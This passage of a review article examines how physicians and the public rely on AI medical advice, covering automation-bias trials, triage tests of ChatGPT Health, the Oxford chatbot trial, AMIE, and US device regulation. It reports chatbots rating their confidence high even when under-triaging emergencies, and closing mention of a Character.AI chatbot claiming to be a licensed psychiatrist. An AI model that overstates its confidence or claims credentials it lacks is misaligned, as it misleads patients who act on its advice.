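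Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half. Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
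|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the treated group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the treated group got sound advice, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three would be about 29 points, double the overall gap of 14.4. The treated physicians would then have been right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

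Qazi and colleagues conclude that errors in the model's advice induced automation bias. The trial's registration, copied in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, likewise treats a larger gap in scores between the two groups as a sign of stronger bias. But every physician in the trial had access to AI, so two kinds of physicians contribute to the gap. Some would have reached the right diagnosis alone but were misled, which is automation bias. Others would have been wrong anyway and missed the good advice that the control group received. A third group without AI would have helped to separate these effects.

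The trial also had no comparison group without AI training, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that they weren't enough to make wrong advice harmless.

### How wrong advice takes hold

Suppose a man has been short of breath for two days, and an AI assistant suggests heart failure before his physician has formed a view. Heart failure becomes her starting point, an effect psychologists call anchoring. She then looks for signs that fit, such as swollen ankles, and doesn't ask about the long flight that would have made her think of a blood clot in the lungs. Accepting the suggestion also takes only seconds, which is faster than checking for a clot with more questions and a scan.

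An assistant can also mislead by leaving something out. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her.

The Pakistani trial shows that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses, but it does not show the steps in between. Physicians chose whether and when to look at the recommendations, and all had the same time limit. Other experiments give some evidence on each step.

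Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Some saw the AI's suggestion before making a diagnosis and others afterwards. Seeing it first increased the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when a language model explained the suggestion. This is weak evidence, because each of the eight conditions had about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy.

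*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides more striking evidence that advice can narrow the search for a diagnosis. In the study, 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases with scans. GPT-4 gave some a single diagnosis, some a ranked list of five with short justifications, and some a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists given the list agreed with that suggestion 63 to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was right. Those given a single diagnosis agreed 25 to 31% of the time, and those given step-by-step reasoning agreed 30% of the time.

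This result is surprising because doctors normally list alternatives to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so radiologists stop considering anything else. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though, because the radiologists weren't all facing the same mistakes. GPT-4's top suggestion was right in 65% of cases with the list, 75% with the single diagnosis and 80% with reasoning.

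The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Qazi's physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a US trial with written cases, found that clinicians using AI took 10.5 to 11.5 minutes per case. If the cases were about as hard, Qazi's physicians weren't severely short of time, and they would probably have less time in a busy clinic.

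### The same advice from "CHEST-AI" and "Dr. S. Johnson"

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians are more careful with advice from a machine than with advice from a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants were told that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as performing as well as experts in the field. Each participant received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones.

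Participants rated the advice on seven-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and whether they would consult the source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point higher when it was labeled as coming from a human rather than an AI (0.53, p = 0.001). The other physicians showed no reliable preference (0.22, p = 0.17). The label did not significantly affect either group's final diagnoses.

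Trust and reliance clearly diverged here. The half-point difference may have been too small to change a decision, or radiologists may have felt they ought to be sceptical of AI. A radiologist may also look for a broken rib once one has been suggested, regardless of who suggested it. Whatever the reason, asking physicians how much they trust an AI is a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

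Expertise made much more difference than the label. The published results imply these rates:

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Followed wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Discrimination | about 40 points | about 13 points |

Radiologists were better than the less specialised physicians at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The less specialised physicians rejected a quarter of the right advice, so greater trust alone does not explain why they accepted more of the wrong advice. The radiologists still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses, although they rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses, and about the same share rejected both.

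The wrong advice did the most harm on X-rays where the disease was in a place readers often miss, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A confident diagnosis of something else gives no warning to a physician who doesn't already know to look there.

Some of these physicians would presumably have made the same mistake without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of 13 Spanish family doctors who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Most of the apparent deference was therefore mistakes that doctors also made without seeing the suggestion, and the 17-point difference could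 be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.

### How far experience protects

Experience within a specialty has an effect similar to that of specialisation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

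| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested the system only on cases it got right would not discover how much worse its junior radiologists are at catching the system's errors.

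The dermatology experiment seems more reassuring. Wrong answers from the AI had almost no effect on the accuracy of the primary care physicians, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. They also tested 623 laypeople, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. When a language model explained the AI's answer, the laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong.

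However, the physicians had the much harder task of naming a disease from a photograph with no list to choose from. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so following bad advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

### Right advice that physicians don't use

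An assistant can also fail to help because physicians ignore it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 US physicians access to the language model GPT-4 for up to six written cases. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

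Some physicians may never have received good advice from the model, although this result is often taken to mean that they rejected it. They had to write their own questions to the model, and many had little practice. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 that produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 82 to 85% with this version, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. Familiarity with AI may explain part of the improvement, since only 8% of these clinicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

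It is easier to tell whether physicians use advice well if they answer before and after seeing it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians working in dermatology did this with CORA, an assistant that links its answers to medical sources. The decisions in which one side was right and the other wrong divide as follows:

| Before seeing the advice | Decisions | Ended with the right answer | Ended with a wrong answer |
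|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) | 61 (36%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) | 17 (35%) |

Physicians ignored right advice and followed wrong advice at almost identical rates. But ignoring right advice led to 61 fewer correct answers and following wrong advice to 17 fewer, because CORA was right much more often than wrong when it and the physician disagreed. A hospital that worried only about over-trust would miss the larger loss. The 17 may still matter more to patients if they include more dangerous mistakes, since a count of correct answers doesn't measure severity.

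Physicians who assessed other systems also trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones. The counts in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) imply that, for a model that reasoned without using tools, 27% of the outputs physicians trusted were wrong and 53% of the outputs they distrusted were right. Physicians made fewer such errors with a model that used tools and showed its steps.

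In the trials by Everett and Spitzer and in the CORA study, physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone. On these cases, someone who copied every AI answer would have done at least as well on average. These results are a poor argument for copying answers in a clinic, because written cases supply the history, examination and test results that a physician normally has to collect. If she collects the wrong facts, the model's answer will be based on them, and she may be the only person who can notice the error.

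### Remedies

Physicians can still be misled when they commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which is the simplest remedy and one that Xu and colleagues recommend. The physicians who used CORA all answered first, and they still changed 17 of 48 right answers to wrong ones.

Clinicians who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's may also do worse when the AI is good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 43 formed their own first. Overall scores were similar, at 85% and 82% respectively, but the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so being influenced by it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's opinions, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

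The AI also seemed to anchor on the clinicians' diagnoses. The system received the clinician's answers along with the case. Although it was told to ignore them, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician may take this repetition as confirmation, though it adds little as a second opinion. Designers could avoid this by withholding the physician's diagnosis from the model until it has produced its own.

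Linked sources are meant to make checking easier. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But as mentioned earlier, physicians were also much less likely to resist wrong answers when a source seemed to support them. They had good reason to take support seriously, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them judged that a source supported its answer, and 66% otherwise. However, a passage can concern the right disease without establishing the diagnosis.

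The size of that drop is uncertain, because physicians who had started out right saw apparent support for a wrong answer in only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the sources at random or test CORA without them, so answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible.

Showing the model's reasoning has mixed results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, while the single diagnosis and the list made no reliable difference. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as with the single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists may have gained mainly from better advice. In cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or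 wrong in all three, reasoning had no clear advantage. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

An assistant could instead stay silent when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). Perhaps some took silence as reassurance, an error of omission. If so, it would be safer for the assistant to say "I can't tell from this information" than to give no message.

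### What physicians say, and what they write in their notes

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those asked about their practice, 72% used AI for at least one task, most often to summarise research, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Although 76% thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, 40% were as concerned as they were excited.

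In the survey, 88% of physicians said that when deciding whether to adopt a tool, it was important that a trusted body validate its safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it. Only 44% said the same about other physicians they know using it. These priorities are sensible, but they concern choosing a tool rather than deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Most respondents also had less AI training than the physicians in Pakistan. Although 73% had some, only 11% of those had received "a lot".

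Using an assistant may raise clinicians' confidence more reliably than their accuracy. In Everett's trial, about 96% of clinicians agreed that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. Among those who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterwards in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

Some evidence from real clinics suggests that physicians don't simply copy a chatbot's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two kinds of notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Frequent copying would probably have produced a detectable difference. But the comparison could easily have missed an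 occasional wrong diagnosis that a physician accepted, and it also gives no sign that the chatbot's good suggestions changed anyone's mind.

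## ChatGPT Health and the public's use of assistants for symptoms

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't know which facts about the patient matter, while physicians who consult a language model usually do. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026), and more than 300 million did by July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

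In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published two studies of such advice. One, from Mount Sinai, tested how well OpenAI's health product assesses urgency. The other, from Oxford, tested whether people make better decisions with a chatbot than with their usual sources. Both had poor results. The Oxford results are more worrying because a chatbot with better medical knowledge would hardly have improved them.

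### Hundreds of physicians and a disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, at first for a small group of users. They could connect US medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, then ask how their cholesterol was changing or what to raise at their next appointment. In July, OpenAI began offering a revised version to all US adults. It can use connected records in any conversation, because early users were having more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space.

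The January announcement gives people many reasons to see the product as expert. More than 260 physicians with experience in 60 countries had given feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. Their work influenced how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician. OpenAI also grades the underlying model with HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. A user's own records may be an even stronger sign of expertise, since an answer that mentions her latest blood test sounds as if it comes from someone who has read her file.

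The same announcement states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it. The July announcement leaves out the sentence about diagnosis and treatment, and instead warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* describes the aim as a "more personalized health companion", which suggests support as well as expertise.

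OpenAI can offer to explain a cholesterol result and disclaim diagnosis without contradicting itself, because these are different tasks. But the distinction is hard to keep when someone has a new symptom and wants to know what it is and whether it can wait. Any useful answer about whether it can wait depends on a guess about what it is.

The number of physicians is also weak evidence of how safe the answers are. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) has more direct evidence. Physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, higher than answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. OpenAI also reports that the share of health answers with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the share before or after, and a fall from 10% to 2.9% would matter much more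 to patients than a fall from 1% to 0.29%. Neither result shows what people did after reading the answers.

### Sixty cases and one letter

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product within days of its launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results and vital signs. Three physicians decided the correct level of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

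Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had difficulty getting care. There were 960 conversations in total (30 × 2 × 16). Every message included instructions for ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information given and to answer with a short explanation, one letter for the urgency and a confidence rating. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

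This table covers the cases with a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Most news coverage concerned the last row. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, meaning its advice was not urgent enough. The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, all about two patients. One had asthma and was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 answers. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the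 blood when the body lacks insulin, and was under-triaged in 5 of 32.

ChatGPT Health did much better on textbook emergencies, which the researchers tested separately. It recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Across both sets, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

The rate in everyday use depends on which emergencies people ask about, and neither 52% nor 17% measures it. Someone with sudden tearing chest pain will probably call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot. Someone whose asthma has been getting worse since the morning is more likely to ask one, so the two difficult cases may deserve more weight than their number alone would give them.

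ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma patient are also worrying. They often described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. But in the version with measurements, the patient's peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) was 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520. The carbon dioxide level was also high, which the researchers considered a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Mount Sinai notes that ChatGPT Health sometimes identified the warning signs in its explanation and still advised waiting. A reader without medical training would probably assume the advice had taken these signs into account.

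Including measurements made the advice more accurate overall, mainly by preventing needless alarm. When the patient could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health was right 65.6% of the time with measurements and 4.7% without them. But in the ketoacidosis case, it missed the emergency in 5 of 16 answers with measurements and in none without them. Some of the wrong answers described normal potassium and creatinine results as reassuring. One case is weak evidence, but a product that invites people to connect their lab results needs to be tested for whether adding those results makes it miss emergencies.

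Other people's opinions also affected the advice. In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Race and gender had no detectable effect.

### Alerts for people in danger

ChatGPT Health was also supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai quotes Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, as saying these alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they would harm themselves.

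The counts suggest that the alerts were erratic, rather than consistently more common for lower-risk patients. They appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had identified a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient hadn't. Of the 41 alerts, 39 came from two of the seven cases. In one of these, the alert always appeared when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also included lab results and vital signs. Adding test results to a message doesn't make a suicidal person safer, so this is a serious fault even if the alerts had no overall bias towards lower risk.

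### OpenAI's reply, and the same cases in other formats

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors. A spokesperson told Advisory Board (2026) that the product is designed for follow-up questions that add context, rather than a single response.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. They gave the same 60 case versions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They varied whether the message kept its original wording or was reworded to sound like a patient's, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could write freely. Two language models then converted the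 free answers into letters.

| Wording and answer | Within the accepted range, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first and last rows, although the models and the medical facts were the same. In the last row, every miss was advice that counted as "within 24–48 hours", though the actual wording was usually more urgent. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't check. The advice is sensible if the patient follows all of it, but it doesn't match any one letter on the four-letter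 scale.

Doctors also disagreed about the right answers. The physician who reviewed a sample of the models' advice did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, and rated 20 of the 23 sampled answers as safe. Since 28 of the original 33 misses were asthma cases, much of the 52% depends on a judgement that other doctors might not share. But this was one physician's opinion, and the original label followed published asthma guidelines.

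These results support OpenAI's complaint about the format, but they don't show that ordinary use is safer. Scores were worst when the prompts were written as a patient would write them and the model could answer freely. Only 37% of free answers asked a direct question, though 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient would have to check or report. Neither study allowed replies, so neither shows whether a longer conversation would have corrected the mistakes.

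### People who could ask follow-up questions

In the Oxford trial, people could reply to the assistant as often as they liked. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

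The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used their usual sources. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
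| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used chatbots. If about a third of chatbot users named one, this odds ratio means that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing the level of care.

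In the table, the rate of naming a relevant condition fell from about 95% to 69% when the model had to rely on what a participant told it, and then to about a third when the participant had to give a final answer.

The first loss came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. A doctor would normally close this gap by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls it the "preformulation gap" and cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients.

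Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told NPR (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*) that the first participant had called it the worst headache they had ever had. A patient may not realise this detail matters, but doctors know to ask about it.

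The second loss happened after the model had mentioned the right condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants ended up naming an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Readers in other experiments had similar trouble telling right medical advice from wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians' ratings clearly distinguished three chatbots, while laypeople rated all three about equally well.

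The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. Participants had to name the conditions relevant to their decision, and someone who rightly chose the emergency department might have listed only one frightening possibility. But the control group answered the same question, so the scoring doesn't explain why the chatbot users did worse.

The models' own errors were a large part of the problem with judging urgency. When given the whole scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who supplied every fact and followed the advice would still often have been wrong. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

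Some participants explained how they decided whether to believe the chatbot. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide, at least when chatbots rate their own. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. Another Oxford participant took a better approach, holding back some information and then using it to test the conditions the model suggested, though this gave the model less to work with at the start.

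### Would newer models do better?

OpenAI responded that the Oxford trial had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. One of the researchers answers in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain.

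The models already named conditions about 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could not have helped much with that. A newer model would have to ask better questions and make its best suggestion harder to overlook. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for context and recognising urgent cases, and physicians who compared answers found that it failed to seek context less often than older models or other physicians did. This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much users' decisions will improve.

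Tests with simulated patients and exam questions are also poor guides to how well people do with these assistants. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did badly on different scenarios. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right.

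No comparable trial of people using models from late 2026 seems to have appeared. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is a much larger trial in which 6,360 people used either an AI chatbot or ordinary internet search. Its results would help show whether the Oxford findings hold in another country, but it finished in July 2025, so it couldn't have tested the newest models.

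The trial has other limits that newer models wouldn't fix. Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and they were not frightened. A real patient might describe her pain more fully because she can feel it, or less clearly because she is panicking.

### Who follows the advice, and who checks it

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online about how they looked for health information. Almost all used search engines, and 63 used chatbots such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Of the chatbot users, 30 said they had followed a chatbot's advice and 12 said they had cross-checked its information.

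Thirty chatbot users followed the advice and 12 checked it, so at least 18, or 29% of all the chatbot users, followed it without checking if both questions concerned the same advice. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, nearly all AI users said they sometimes verified answers. The two results are compatible because people who check only sometimes might not have checked the health advice that Yun and Bickmore asked about.

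People followed information from chatbots less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and they also checked it less often. Yun and Bickmore conclude that people seemed more cautious about following chatbots. That fits the lower rate of following but not the lower rate of checking. Perhaps people asked chatbots about less important things, or didn't check advice they didn't intend to follow.

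The survey included only 63 chatbot users, so the true share who followed the advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 60%, even if the sample was representative. The survey also predates ChatGPT Health, and people who have connected their medical records may behave differently. OpenAI advises users to verify important information, but only a minority of the surveyed users reported doing so.

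### When a physician watches the conversation

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in principle avoids both losses in the Oxford trial. It interviews the patient, summarises the information it has gathered and invites corrections before suggesting any diagnoses. A doctor then sees the patient and makes the decision.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live by screen share, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger, became very distressed or asked to end it, or if the conversation might cause clinical harm. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before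 the visit. Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis.

The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations. They stepped in with comments three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The absence of stops is encouraging, but by the usual rule of thumb (3 / 100) it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 300 million users a week, 3% would be nine million people.

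The study also excluded many of the riskiest patients. Clinic staff had already determined that nobody in it needed emergency care, so it provides almost no evidence about the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants had to use a computer rather than a phone and have English as their main language.

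AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases. Its top three suggestions included the diagnosis in 75% of cases, and its full list of up to seven included it in 90%. A clinician can use a list of seven possibilities because she can examine the patient and order tests. The Oxford participants chose badly from about two possibilities, so a list that includes the right diagnosis 90% of the time would be much less useful to someone at home alone.

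These figures may also be somewhat too high. The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, and no test confirmed their diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. If AMIE's list influenced a clinician, the two could agree even when both were wrong. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, which is consistent with such influence, but those illnesses may also have been easier to recognise.

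Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's plans were for research only, so no patient acted on them.

Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after they talked with AMIE and stayed higher after the appointment. The improvement may be partly due to the supervising physician, who talked to each patient and corrected any errors before the second questionnaire. The study also had no comparison group. In interviews, patients often described AMIE as empathetic, said they felt understood, and liked its detailed questions, so they seem to have seen it as both supportive and competent. Yet they gave neutral ratings more often for honesty and trustworthiness, and for confidentiality, than for other qualities.

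The clinicians trusted the information from AMIE in 64% of the 44 cases where they had read it and completed the survey. In 57%, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In another 16 cases, they hadn't had a chance to read it before the appointment, so a hospital that promised patients a clinician's check would need to make sure the check took place.

Adam Rodman, one of the physicians who led the study, told Riddle that he discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies. He thinks the best time to use it is shortly before or after seeing a doctor. This advice fits the evidence, but it is of little use to someone who can't get an appointment. By contrast, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is much better than nothing. The Oxford control group's results suggest that the NHS website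 and a search engine may be better than a chatbot for naming conditions.

### Wellness tool or medical device

In the United States, the amount of testing a health assistant needs before release depends largely on its intended use. US law defines a medical device as a product intended for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to those purposes. It also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health-care professionals who can review the reasons for themselves, but that exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

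A step counter with a chatbot that suggests evening walks is a wellness product. Its maker doesn't have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the suggestions work, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive health claims. An app that claims to detect pneumonia from a cough is a medical device, and the evidence its maker must provide depends on the risk. Makers of many moderate-risk devices need only show that their product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The riskiest devices need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials.

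ChatGPT Health is harder to classify as a wellness product or a medical device. Help with a workout plan is clearly wellness, but advice that someone with asthma can wait a day for care is hard to call unrelated to disease. OpenAI's statement that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" closely follows the legal definition of a device. The July announcement omits that statement, but the omission doesn't by itself change the product's legal status. None of OpenAI's announcements mentions an FDA review.

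The FDA can also consider how a company designs and promotes a product, not just how the company describes it. Still, a rule based on intended use gives companies a reason to say their products don't diagnose, even when they know people will ask for a diagnosis. The disclaimer may determine what a company has to prove, but the person with asthma needs the same accuracy with or without it.

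## Chatbots that claim a medical licence

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's answers can be wrong and does not call the product a doctor. On Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, a Pennsylvania state investigator found a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. On 1 May 2026 the state's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI.

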